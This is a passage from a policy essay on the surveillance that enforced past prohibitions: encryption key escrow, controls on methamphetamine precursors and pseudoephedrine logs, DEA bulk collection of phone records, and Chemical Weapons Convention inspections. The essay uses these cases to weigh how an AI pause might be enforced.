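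Eleven people's memories of events more than twenty years earlier are weak evidence, and several of the eleven had fought over the policy. Deutch's memos, written at the time, support the emphasis on industry but suggest that Congress mattered more than Jarvis and Martin allow. He warned that doing nothing would risk "unacceptable decontrol legislation". Privacy groups also helped companies turn a commercial complaint into a public cause. Baker thought that Silicon Valley and the privacy groups usually win when they work together, and that the privacy groups are much weaker alone. Blaze doubts that anything could have saved Clipper. Clipper needed a special chip when software could encrypt at almost no extra cost, and a growing store of keys would have attracted thieves.

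### Whether export controls created the demand for access

The strongest argument for blaming the export controls is that firms needed the government's permission to export, so it could ask for something in return. Blaze calls the export rules the government's "main leverage" for key escrow, and the escrow policy collapsed as that leverage weakened. On this reading, the export rules nearly led firms to build a wiretapping feature into software sold domestically.

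The best case for the opposite reading starts with AT&T's phone, which worried officials because Americans could buy it in the United States. Police also demanded access where no export rule applied. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which Congress passed in October 1994, required telephone companies to design their networks so that police with legal authority could tap them. The FBI had sought the law because digital switching and services such as call forwarding made wiretaps harder. CALEA largely left encryption alone, requiring a company to decrypt a call only if it had supplied the encryption and could undo it.

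CALEA remained in force, and in 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended it to broadband and to internet phone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network. The law also created some of the danger that critics of key escrow had predicted. In 2024 the US government disclosed that hackers working for China had broken into telephone companies and copied information that was subject to court-ordered surveillance requests.

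The NSA's covert work is further evidence that the demand for access did not depend on export controls. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about a programme called Bullrun, in which the agency tried to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and influence international standards. According to the *New York Times*, the documents appeared to confirm that the NSA had planted a weakness in a standard random number generator, which encryption programs use to make keys. RSA, whose president had campaigned against key recovery, had made that generator the default in one of its products.

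A British intelligence document from 2010 described a decade of aggressive American work on breaking internet encryption, which would have begun at about the time the export rules loosened. Jarvis and Martin suggest that the NSA may have invested more in covert access because it had lost the public argument. If so, ending the prohibition shifted some surveillance to covert methods. But the timing fits other explanations equally well, since internet use was growing quickly and the September 2001 attacks led to more intelligence work of all kinds.

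The second reading is stronger. Officials wanted access before the bargain and continued to want it afterward, and the export controls gave them a temporary means of pursuing it. Enforcing the controls didn't require key recovery, because the government could tell a 40-bit product from a 56-bit one by testing it, without being able to read anyone's messages. The bargain was opportunistic, and it counts against licensing regimes in general, because any official who can refuse a licence can ask for something unrelated in exchange for granting it. A law that limited licence conditions to the purpose of the ban would remove much of that temptation.

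### Britain's order to Apple and Europe's scanning proposal

The dispute has continued without any ban on encryption. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the government issue a technical capability notice, a secret order requiring a company to stay able to assist investigations. Apple received one about Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to a user's iCloud files on the user's own devices, out of Apple's reach. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain in February 2025 (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The government later narrowed its demand to users in the United Kingdom, and Apple challenged that order too, according to *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026).

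For almost two years the government refused to say whether any notice existed. In November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026) rejected the government's argument that confirmation would damage national security, and confirmed that the notice existed. The tribunal has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful, and the text remains secret. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that the parties are aiming for a full hearing in the first half of 2027, and that in late November users outside Britain could still turn on the feature.

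In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a different kind of access, which would have let authorities order messaging services to scan users' messages for child sexual abuse material. On services with end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can read, the scanning would have had to happen on the user's device. In November 2023 the European Parliament backed a version that exempted encrypted messages and limited scanning orders to people or groups under suspicion. The member states were divided until November 2025, when they agreed on a position that would let companies continue to scan voluntarily but not require them to, and took it into negotiations with the Parliament.

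### How intrusive the access schemes were

Clipper and key recovery would have stored every user's keys without requiring suspicion, but let officials read only the messages of people named in a warrant or similar order. The 1996 bargain also made exporters report on their foreign customers. The agencies holding Clipper keys had to log each release, and investigators could not keep a key for later use, but a future administration could have rewritten the procedures that set those limits.

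The original European proposal for compulsory scanning would have been much more intrusive than any of this, because software would have examined the messages of people nobody suspected. Britain's order falls somewhere in between, because police still need legal authority to read an account, but everyone in Britain lost the option of keeping iCloud files that Apple could not open.

The key-recovery obligations shrank when the policy failed, whereas CALEA's grew. Key escrow did not give the police the reliable access to encrypted communications that it was meant to provide, though they seem to have managed without it for years. Denning, who had supported Clipper, later said that the FBI was not having much trouble with encryption at the time. Blaze cites the federal wiretap report for 2010, which found that investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps and that it never stopped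 them from obtaining the evidence. Those figures predate the spread of default encryption on phones and messaging services, so they are weak evidence of how much access police have lost since.

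## Controls on the ingredients of illegal drugs, 1988 to 2026

People can copy a computer program at almost no cost, but somebody has to manufacture every kilogram of a chemical, so the authorities have a physical supply to track. Precursors are the chemicals used to make a drug, an explosive or a chemical weapon. The main precursors of methamphetamine, an addictive stimulant, are ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are also ordinary ingredients of cold and allergy medicines. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) note in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* that making them takes a complex, large-scale industrial process, so there are few producers. In 1988 American officials began monitoring the companies that traded these chemicals in bulk. By the end of 2006 they also required a signature from nearly everyone who bought a packet of decongestant.

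### Watching the wholesale trade

The 1988 United Nations convention against drug trafficking made such monitoring an international duty. Article 12, which Spain's tax authority (Agencia Tributaria) reproduces in *International regulations*, requires states to monitor international trade in the precursors on two lists. Manufacturers, importers, exporters, wholesalers and retailers must tell the authorities about suspicious orders. States must also warn one another about suspect shipments and provide for seizing a listed chemical, given enough evidence that it is meant for illegal drugs.

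The main tool for controlling trade across borders is the pre-export notification. If an importing country asks for these notices, the exporting country must report a planned shipment before it leaves. Each notice lists the exporter and importer, the chemical, the quantity, and the expected date and point of entry, but contains nothing about the people who eventually buy medicine made from the chemical. In INCB (1998), the International Narcotics Control Board, the UN body that oversees the drug treaties, listed the governments that had asked for notices. Since 2006 governments have been able to send them online. Governments also estimate how much of each chemical their legitimate industries need in a year, so an order far above the estimate stands out. By January 2023 the convention covered 33 precursors, according to the World Trade Organization (WTO).

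The United States passed its own law, the Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act, in the same year. It covered 12 precursors and eight other chemicals used to make drugs. Firms had to keep records of transactions above set thresholds for four years if the chemical was a precursor and two years if it was not. They did not have to register. Mcphail, Caldrone and colleagues (1991), in *Drug Control*, a review for Senator Edward Kennedy, found that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had to work out for itself which companies handled the chemicals.

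Registration came later, and the DEA now requires it of importers, exporters, manufacturers, distributors and some retailers of 47 listed chemicals. These firms must also file suspicious-transaction reports, which notify the authorities of an unusual order or customer. According to the DEA training slides *Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act (CMEA) Overview and Requirements* (Reed, 2025), a firm should report an extraordinary quantity, an uncommon method of payment or delivery, or anything else that suggests the buyer will break the law. It must alert a DEA office as soon as it can and follow up in writing within 15 days. Some countries later asked shops that sell ingredients for explosives to file suspicious-transaction reports too.

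This arrangement works only if firms would rather lose an order than their registration, and some firms chose to make the sale. DEA (2026) describes an operation in which agents arrested six executives of three Canadian chemical companies, who had knowingly sold pseudoephedrine in bulk to American methamphetamine makers.

### From bulk powder to cold tablets

The 1988 Act covered ephedrine and pseudoephedrine only as bulk powder. Dobkin and colleagues trace how methamphetamine makers responded to each federal law by switching to a source that it left alone:

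| Year | What the law newly restricted | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Bulk powder | Tablets and other processed forms |
| 1993 | Ephedrine tablets sold without prescription; closer DEA oversight of suppliers | Pseudoephedrine tablets |
| 1996 | Sales of more than 24 grams; monthly reports from mail-order firms | Tablets in blister packs |
| 2000 | Sales of more than 9 grams | Tablets in blister packs |
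| 2004–2006 | Ordinary retail sales, first under state laws and then under a federal one | Many buyers who each stay under the limit |

Each extension covered smaller transactions, and so more people. In about 18 years, the controls expanded from chemical traders handling drums of powder to anyone buying a blister pack of decongestant. Lawmakers kept amending the rules because earlier amendments had not fixed them, and they never decided to monitor the public in general.

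Illegal laboratories were a reason to continue the controls, because they can explode and they contaminate homes with toxic waste. According to GAO's *State Approaches Taken to Control Access to Key Methamphetamine Ingredient* (2013), the police reported more than 24,000 laboratory incidents in 2004, including dump sites and seizures of equipment. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted retail sales of medicines containing the precursors, and 24 of them made shops keep a log of buyers. Congress then passed the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which became law in March 2006 as part of the renewal of the Patriot Act, the main American counter-terrorism law of the period. The medicine rules cannot have been mainly a by-product of counter-terrorism, because so many states had already acted.

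### Signing for cold medicine

DEA's *CMEA General Information* (2006) sets out the federal limits. A shop may sell a customer up to 3.6 grams of the active ingredient a day, and nobody may knowingly buy more than 9 grams in 30 days. Mail-order sellers and temporary stalls may sell a customer up to 7.5 grams in 30 days. Nine grams is 366 of the common 30-milligram pseudoephedrine tablets, or about twelve a day, so an ordinary patient is unlikely to reach the limit.

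The seller must keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. The buyer shows photo identification, gives a name and address, and signs. The seller checks the name against the identification and records the product, the quantity and the time. A customer under 18 who lacks the usual identification can show a school report card. The only purchase exempt from the log is a single package containing no more than 60 milligrams of pseudoephedrine, which is two of those tablets. A false entry can bring five years in prison and a fine of $250,000.

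Sellers must keep each entry for at least two years. They may disclose entries to the DEA and to state and local police, and the law protects them from civil liability if they do so in good faith. The rules in Reed's slides do not require the police to name a suspect or get a warrant first, but they prohibit anyone from accessing, using or sharing the entries except to comply with drug law or recall a product.

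Pharmacies using paper logs cannot see what a customer bought at another pharmacy, so many states adopted electronic tracking. Most used the National Precursor Log Exchange, a database that links sellers across state lines and can block a sale that would take the buyer over the limit. A private company, Appriss, developed and managed the exchange's software, and the manufacturers of pseudoephedrine medicines paid for it. GAO found that police can use such systems to look for suspicious buyers, find laboratories and support prosecutions.

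The manufacturers had a commercial reason to pay. The alternative under discussion was to require a prescription, and a study backed by their trade association estimated that this would cut use of the medicines by 83%, according to Pink Sheet's *GAO Backs Prescription Pseudoephedrine Approach* (2013). PBS also reported that the industry favoured electronic tracking. A database of customers let companies keep selling to nearly all of them, so in this case the looser restriction on sales involved more surveillance.

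### The shortage of 1995

The most successful intervention predated all of these logs. Over 18 months ending in 1995, the DEA and foreign officials blocked or seized about 200 tons of ephedrine bound for drug cartels, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) studies what happened to methamphetamine when the supply of precursors broke down in mid-1995.

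The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, treatment admissions by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. Felony arrests for methamphetamine halved, but the study found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests nearly returned to their old levels within eighteen months.

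The shortage was so large and sudden that these changes are hard to attribute to a slow trend in drug use. But the study tracks outcomes over time around a single event, and Dobkin and colleagues warn that little can be learned from such evidence about how long a control will work, because other things in the market also change. Cunningham and Finlay (2012) added a second event, the pseudoephedrine controls of 1997, and used both to study whether parents' methamphetamine use sends children into foster care. An earlier study by a different Cunningham, with Liu, also found that precursor controls in the 1990s reduced harm substantially but temporarily.

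Dobkin and Nicosia thought the 1995 action was quite possibly the DEA's greatest success against the supply of a major illegal drug. They attributed it to "a highly concentrated input supply market" and doubted that it could be repeated with cocaine or heroin, in a passage quoted in Shostack's *It's hard to change a market*. *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy* describes dips in cocaine availability after American chemical controls in 1989 and 2006, but these were also temporary and their cause is unclear.

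The 1995 result only partly supports either side of the argument about surveillance. The DEA disrupted a national drug market by acting against suppliers, without recording who bought cold medicine. But the disruption ended when illegal producers found other sources, and over the next decade officials extended controls towards pharmacy sales.

### What logs and prescriptions achieved

The state laws of 2004 to 2006 took effect at different times, so Dobkin and colleagues could compare changes in states that had just passed a law with changes elsewhere in the same months. They estimate that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%. Small laboratories declined most, so domestic production fell less, by their estimate about 25%.

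The researchers found no rise in the price of methamphetamine after adjusting for quality, no significant change in its use, and no change in drug arrests. No survey was detailed enough to measure use by state and month, so they relied on positive drug tests among workers and hospital patients. These people are not typical of all users, but the results closely tracked surveys of the general population. Most likely, users switched to methamphetamine made elsewhere, and the DEA saw imports from Mexico rise at about the same time.

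Having fewer laboratories benefits the neighbours even if drug use stays the same, but GAO found that laboratory incidents fell nationwide only until 2007 and then rose again. It attributed the rise mainly to a new technique for making small amounts and to "smurfing", in which an organiser recruits people to each buy the legal quantity at several shops. Electronic tracking could stop one person from buying too much, but it could not distinguish recruits from people treating a cold, and GAO concluded that it had not reduced laboratory incidents. The Tennessee Comptroller's *Comptroller Releases Report on Methamphetamine Production in Tennessee* (2013) likewise reported that small laboratories were still operating despite laws that tracked purchases.

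Oregon and Mississippi went further and made the medicines available only by prescription. Laboratory incidents fell in both states, and officials there attributed much of the decline to the prescription rule. GAO tested that claim statistically in Oregon and concluded that the rule appeared to have helped, but it did not yet have enough data to do the same for Mississippi. Doctors and pharmacists did not report a substantial increase in work. Nobody had good figures on what patients spent to obtain prescriptions.

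Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker studied a prescription-only law by comparing the state that passed it with a weighted mix of other states, chosen to resemble that state before its law changed. They concluded that such laws can reduce the number of small laboratories, but found no effect on the price of methamphetamine. They did not expect use of the drug to change much, since production could move out of state.

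Prescriptions also create records. GAO used pseudoephedrine data from the prescription monitoring programme run by Mississippi's pharmacy board. But far fewer people buy a medicine if they have to see a doctor first, so requiring a prescription probably led to fewer recorded purchases than allowing sales without one. Oregon and Mississippi both dropped the requirement in January 2022 and returned to electronically tracked sales without a prescription.

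### Where production moved

By 2013, Mexican trafficking organisations made about 80% of the illegal methamphetamine Americans used, according to DEA estimates cited by GAO. Their largest laboratories, in Mexico and California, could each produce more than ten pounds a day. The small American laboratories that depended on cold medicine made less than two ounces at a time.

*Evaluation of Amphetamine-Related Hospitalizations and Associated Clinical Outcomes and Costs* reports that amphetamine-related hospitalisations in the United States, a rough measure of the drug's harms, fell from about 84,000 in 2005 to 55,000 in 2008, then rose to 206,000 in 2015. The fall coincided with the retail restrictions, but the state-by-state comparison suggests they did not cause it. The rise happened while pharmacies across the country were logging sales.

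The results were similar in the Czech Republic, where the methamphetamine market also consisted largely of small producers. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that restricting precursors did not clearly reduce arrests or poisonings. Organised crime and foreign nationals became more involved in the market.

The same pattern has appeared in the wholesale trade in fentanyl, a synthetic opioid much stronger than heroin. After China banned all fentanyl-type drugs in 2019, Chinese suppliers increasingly sold the ingredients to Mexican producers instead of shipping the finished drug. The UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs put two fentanyl precursors under international control in 2017, three more in 2022 and another two in 2024, and traffickers kept switching to unlisted chemicals. In November 2025 China began to require licences for exports of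 13 chemicals to the United States, Mexico and Canada. These controls have not led to anything like the medicine log, because households do not buy fentanyl precursors, whereas the methamphetamine controls led to monitoring of the public because millions of people had an innocent use for the same chemical.

### Wholesale and retail monitoring compared

| | Wholesale stage | Retail stage |
|---|---|---|
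| **Whom did the authorities watch?** | Makers, traders and distributors of listed chemicals | Nearly everyone who bought the medicines, and the shops that sold them |
| **What did they record?** | Larger transactions, planned exports and unusual orders | Name, address, signature, product, quantity and time |
| **What suspicion did they need?** | None for routine records; something odd for a report | None |
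| **Who held the records, and who could reuse them?** | Firms kept them; governments shared export notices | Sellers and, in many states, an industry-funded database; police could use them to enforce drug law |
| **Did the monitoring shrink?** | No: the US list grew from 20 chemicals to 47 | No: the log was still compulsory in December 2025 |
| **Did the rule achieve its aim?** | For some months, on a large scale | Fewer laboratories for a few years, with no measurable fall in drug use |

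The retail stage fits the critics' prediction better than anything in the history of encryption exports. The rule required records of purchases by millions of innocent people, and it continued after most production had moved beyond its reach. Still, each entry is about one product, and nobody can reconstruct a person's movements or friendships from purchases of decongestant. The DEA was meanwhile collecting other records from which movements or friendships could be reconstructed.

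### Records of calls abroad, 1992 to 2013

In January 1992 Attorney General William Barr approved a DEA programme to analyse telephone records, which the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General (2019) describes in *A Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Use of Administrative Subpoenas*. From 1993 the DEA ordered phone companies to hand over records of all calls from the United States to countries it judged to be connected with drugs. Each record contained the two phone numbers and the date, time and length of the call, but not what people said or the subscribers' names. The DEA deleted records after two years.

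*USA Today* revealed the scale of the programme in 2015. Its sources said the DEA had logged virtually all calls to as many as 116 countries, including Canada and Mexico (The Intercept, 2015). These officials, most of them anonymous, thought the programme had served as a model for the NSA's later collection of Americans' phone records (ABA Journal, *DEA tracked billions of international phone calls in 'blueprint' for NSA program*).

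No judge approved the collection. Drug law lets the DEA issue its own subpoenas, which are written demands for records that are "relevant or material" to a drug investigation. The DEA used this power to demand everyone's records and then search them for the relevant ones. The Inspector General found no sign that the DEA or the Justice Department had fully considered whether the law allowed this. New attorneys general received a briefing that typically covered the collection in three or four minutes.

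To search the database, an investigator had to give a reason for suspecting that a number was connected with an active case. At first the case had to involve drugs, and one official recalled a "very hard line" on this before 2006. Afterwards, other federal agencies sometimes used the records to investigate other crimes. Homeland Security agents, for example, used the database to investigate a breach of the trade embargo against Iran. This function creep contradicted the assurance to phone companies in the subpoenas that the government would use the records only for drug enforcement. The DEA could not say how often it had happened. The agency had told Congress in 2007 that it kept a detailed trail for auditing searches, but it never conducted an audit.

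Agents also had instructions to keep the results out of court papers and to obtain the same evidence again by ordinary means, such as a new subpoena for one phone. The DEA calls this practice parallel construction. The Inspector General did not object to the practice itself, but was troubled by training materials that told agents not to share the original results with prosecutors, who may have a duty to disclose evidence to the defence.

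The DEA used the same power to collect purchase records. From 2008 to 2013 it ordered major sellers of a certain device, which the published report does not name, to identify everyone who bought one. It then ran the names through police databases to find people worth investigating. The DEA credited the programme with 131 arrests and the seizure of about $48 million in cash, though some of these results came from other work. FBI agents refused to take part, and one called it "a general fishing expedition". The DEA stopped in September 2013, after the Inspector General began asking questions, but tens of thousands of purchase records remained on its servers. This is very close to what critics of an AI pause fear, because the device was legal and most of its buyers were not suspected of anything.

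The bulk collection of phone records also ended in 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA. The DEA asked to restart it, then withdrew the request in August 2014 in favour of a narrower system, in which phone companies keep the records and search them for numbers that investigators specify. Under a similar programme, Hemisphere, AT&T had searched its own billions of call records for police agencies since 2007, and the DEA was the largest user. Both programmes were still active when the Inspector General reported in 2019. A less redacted version of that report, released in 2025, gave more detail about AT&T's "advanced" searches, which appear to have included finding the new number of someone who had changed phones, according to The Intercept (2025).

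### Banning an ingredient and banning a drug

The DEA would have wanted the phone records even if Congress had never regulated precursors, because it valued them mainly for tracing how traffickers abroad directed their networks in the United States. Its subpoena power came from the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, and Congress had given the Treasury a similar power for narcotics in 1955. The programme did have some connection to precursor controls, since the subpoena power extends to investigations of listed chemicals and a country could be put on the programme's list because it was a source of them.

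The buyer and seller of an illegal drug both want the sale, so neither is likely to report it, and police have to discover it through informants, phone records and wiretaps. In 2010, drugs were the most serious offence under investigation in 84% of wiretaps in the United States. Those wiretaps needed a judge's approval and targeted particular suspects, so they were far more restrained than the bulk collection of phone records, but they let investigators listen to conversations. Controls on ingredients largely avoid the problem of unreported sales, because a chemical distributor has a lawful business to protect and can often recognise an odd order. Retail sales of cold medicine fall between the two, since the shop is willing to cooperate but cannot tell which customers are buying for a drug laboratory.

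An AI pause could resemble the control of an ingredient or the ban on a drug, depending on what it prohibits. A limit on selling large numbers of advanced chips would apply to companies that have lawful business to lose. A ban on running models that many people already have and want to keep would have willing violators and prompt few complaints. Drug enforcement came to rely on communications surveillance under those same conditions.

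Even so, enforcing drug laws did not strictly require everyone's phone records. The DEA argued in 2013 that without them it would struggle to identify traffickers' American operations, and the FBI agreed that the work would be substantially harder. But a year later the DEA accepted targeted searches, and FBI rules already required agents to have a specific investigation before using the same subpoena power. The bulk collection was therefore largely opportunistic, although the drug ban provided the legal authority and justification for it. The attacks of September 2001 cannot explain the collection, which began eight years earlier.

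## Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 to 2026

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons entirely. Countries began signing it in January 1993, and it took effect in April 1997. Members must destroy any chemical weapons they have and ban everyone on their territory from making them. International inspectors visit private factories to check that chemical companies are not secretly making weapons, and they do not need to suspect the owners of anything. The treaty covers far more chemicals than the American controls on drug ingredients, but it has not led to anything like the log of people who buy cold medicine.

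### Why inspectors needed access to private factories

Earlier arms treaties mostly limited weapons that armed forces had already deployed, many of which satellites could count. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1993), a study for Congress, explained why satellites would not be enough to verify a ban on chemical weapons. Nerve gas does not require the large, specialised and costly industry that nuclear weapons do, and a commercial chemical plant could switch to making it. Because the industry had no chokepoint, inspectors would need to be able to visit any of tens of thousands of plants worldwide.

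Governments negotiated the convention for two decades. Iraq's gas attacks on Iran in the 1980s, and Saddam Hussein's threat to use gas in the 1991 Gulf War, pushed them to finish. The major American chemical companies supported the treaty but worried that inspectors from rival countries would steal trade secrets. The same worry later helped defeat a plan for biological weapons inspections. The Office of Technology Assessment thought inspections might add only slightly to the risk, since industrial spies had many other methods, and that companies could manage it by preparing carefully. It expected the paperwork to burden small firms most.

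### What companies must declare

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspections. Each member state collects annual reports, called declarations, from its own companies and sends them to the OPCW. The treaty sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. A fourth category covers most other organic (carbon-based) chemicals.

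| Category | Examples | Yearly amount at which a site must declare |
|---|---|---|
| **Schedule 1:** weapons and close ingredients, with few peaceful uses | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | More than 100 grams for most laboratories; a country may hold one tonne at most |
| **Schedule 2:** ingredients with some industrial use | Thiodiglycol, used in ink and in mustard gas | Between 1 kilogram and 1 tonne, depending on the chemical |
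| **Schedule 3:** chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes |
| **Unlisted organic chemicals** | Ingredients of many pesticides, dyes and medicines | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

The threshold in the last row is lower because nerve agents contain phosphorus, and often fluorine or sulphur, so a plant that already handles these elements would be easier to convert. Some countries collect more data than the treaty requires. Britain collects data on any quantity of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical and reports the small amounts to the OPCW as national totals, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

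The schedules determine who must report, but the ban also covers chemicals that aren't on them. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon if someone intends to use it as one, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for students at a mock UN conference.

### A visit to one plant

Suppose an American plant makes 500 tonnes a year of an unlisted phosphorus compound for weedkiller. Early each year, the company sends a declaration to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also regulates encryption exports. The company reports the plant's location, its main activities, and its approximate output, chosen from a few broad ranges. It does not have to name the compound. The government must forward the information to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year the declaration covers.

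The OPCW uses software to choose plants of this kind at random, while spreading visits fairly among countries and accounting for what each site has declared. It must notify the government at least 120 hours before the inspectors reach the plant. Under the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title, officials should pass the notice to the owner within six hours, along with the inspectors' names and the basis for choosing the site.

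US law requires an FBI agent to accompany the inspectors. It bars staff of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration from joining them, so those agencies cannot use a weapons inspection to look for pollution or unsafe working conditions. This exclusion is an unusually direct safeguard against function creep, although the FBI agent's presence gives the police a view of the plant they would not otherwise have had.

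When the inspectors arrive, the plant's staff have up to three hours to describe the site, its work and its safety rules. The visit then lasts no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. Inspectors may examine anything at the site that is relevant to compliance, including records, equipment and vehicles. They may not look at data on finances, prices, sales, staff, research or patents unless the treaty requires it.

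The plant can also use managed access, a set of rules that lets a site protect secrets while showing that it complies. Staff can cover sensitive equipment, clear papers from desks and log off computers. If the inspectors want a sample, the owner decides who takes it, and no sample may leave the United States for analysis. The inspectors can analyse the sample on site with an instrument that compares it with a library of chemical signatures. In "blinded" mode, the software displays only matches with chemicals relevant to the treaty, so inspectors can rule out a nerve agent without learning the recipe for the weedkiller. This is close to the ideal inspection in Coe and Vaynman's model, which reveals only whether a state is complying. Inspectors do not often take samples. They did so on one of their three visits to British makers of unlisted organic chemicals in 2025.

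The OPCW then writes a report, which the Bureau of Industry and Security forwards to the plant for comment. The bureau also lists any problems to fix, and the company has 90 days to report what the visit cost it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defines confidential business information broadly enough to include any chemical structure, manufacturing process or sale. American law exempts this information from public records requests but lets officials share it with other federal agencies to enforce any law. The limit on the medicine log is stricter, since police may use its entries only to enforce drug law.

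### Challenge inspections

The treaty also lets a member that suspects another of cheating request a challenge inspection of any location, declared or not. The accused state may get only 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country. It cannot veto the inspection, but it can use managed access to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations gives the owner four hours to consent, after which the government starts seeking a warrant. The inspection can last up to 84 hours. The site may ask to limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the convention's schedules or their breakdown products.

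As far as the public record shows, no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW still trains its staff to carry one out, according to its *Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026).

### The dispute over unreasonable searches

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. A criminal search warrant requires probable cause, meaning good reason to believe the search will find evidence of a crime. American critics argued that the treaty left out this protection, because its text let foreign inspectors choose what to examine without asking a judge.

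In *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 1998 law review article, Rotunda compared the treaty's inspections to the general warrants that British customs officers used in colonial America. He pointed out that the Supreme Court had struck down warrantless workplace safety inspections in 1978, even though they were narrower than the treaty's. He expected searches of more than 10,000 American businesses, and noted that a challenge inspection could target even a private garage or bedroom. He also argued that the Constitution required the government to compensate any company whose trade secrets an inspector stole.

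Rotunda's most original argument was that the treaty's gaps made its searches harder to justify. During a challenge inspection, inspectors may check trucks leaving the site but not private cars, although a car boot could hold a dangerous quantity of nerve agent. He cited a 1997 decision in which the Supreme Court rejected drug tests for political candidates, partly because candidates could easily evade them. He reasoned that courts should be less willing to allow a search without suspicion if it is unlikely to catch anyone.

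Hersey and Ventura (1998) focused on surprise inspections in *Challenging Challenge Inspections*. They predicted that the Justice Department would be unlikely to satisfy the Fourth Amendment when it sought warrants for these inspections. They also objected to a clause in a draft law that would have stopped judges from blocking unconstitutional inspections.

The U.S. Department of Justice had already addressed some of this in *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996), a statement to a Senate subcommittee. The department expected most owners to consent to inspections. If the owner of a declared plant refused, officials could seek an administrative warrant. They would have to show that they had chosen the site under reasonable, neutral rules, but would not need to show that anyone had broken the law. The department thought this was enough because chemical manufacturers already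 worked under extensive environmental and safety regulation. Inspecting an undeclared site might require a criminal warrant. If the evidence was too weak to get one, the United States could refuse entry without breaking the treaty, because the treaty lets governments take their constitutional obligations into account.

Rotunda disputed the claim about regulation, arguing that the Supreme Court had limited its exception for closely regulated businesses to a few trades, such as liquor, firearms and mining, and that a soap factory did not belong with them. This is a good objection to warrantless inspections but a weaker one to the department's plan, which called for a warrant whenever an owner refused an inspection, except in an emergency.

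Congress settled the matter in October 1998 with a law that gave the critics much of what they wanted. Under the U.S. Code, an owner can refuse consent to an inspection "for any reason or no reason". Officials then need an administrative warrant for a routine visit and a criminal warrant, based on probable cause, for any challenge inspection. The second rule is stricter than the Justice Department had expected for declared plants, where it had thought an administrative warrant would be enough.

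The law also caps routine inspections. To get an administrative warrant for a plant that handles Schedule 2, Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals, officials must show that it has not already had "more than 1 routine inspection in the current calendar year". Read literally, this allows a second visit in the same year but not a third. For plants that handle Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals, officials must also show that the visit would not cause the number of routine inspections nationwide "to exceed 20 in a calendar year". Both caps apply only to warrants, so neither stops an owner from agreeing to more visits.

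These protections gave American companies privacy partly by weakening the treaty's only means of forcing entry to an undeclared site. A foreign government's suspicions may rest on secret intelligence that it would not want to show an American judge. The law also lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, and other governments could cite that exception to justify their own refusals.

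### Bond v. United States

The 1998 law also made it a crime to possess or use a chemical weapon, and prosecutors later tried to apply that provision to an ordinary assault. In 2006 Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her friend. Over several months she spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times. The friend suffered one minor burn on her thumb. Local police did little, but federal postal inspectors set up cameras and identified Bond. Prosecutors charged her with using a chemical weapon, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

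The law's wording favoured the prosecutors, because it covered any toxic chemical held for a non-peaceful purpose, but all nine Supreme Court justices sided with Bond in 2014. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, held that courts should not treat a local poisoning as a breach of an arms treaty without a much clearer instruction from Congress. Pennsylvania's own laws were enough to punish it. The other three thought that the law did cover Bond's conduct but that Congress had no power to prohibit it.

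The decision stopped prosecutors from turning a law about chemical warfare into a general federal law on poisoning. It limited function creep only in criminal charges and did not restrict how other agencies may use information from declarations and inspections. The cameras that caught Bond had nothing to do with the treaty.

### How many sites the inspectors visit

British officials contact about 350 companies, universities and other organisations each year. In 2025 inspectors made five visits to Britain. Three were to makers of unlisted organic chemicals, a group in which 66 organisations had filed declarations. Two were to government facilities at Porton Down, one for Schedule 1 chemicals and one for storing and destroying old weapons. Worldwide, the OPCW long planned 241 industry inspections a year, then cut the number to 200 for 2024 and 2025. It will return to 241 in 2027, according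 to the UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the conference of states parties*.

These numbers are far smaller than the more than 10,000 American businesses that Rotunda expected inspectors to search. The files, which companies, national governments and the OPCW hold, describe sites, chemicals and quantities and contain almost no information about the public. Inspectors can make routine visits without any suspicion of wrongdoing. This is the most intrusive feature of the system, but a plant that makes hundreds of tonnes of chemicals a year has less claim to privacy than a person buying medicine.

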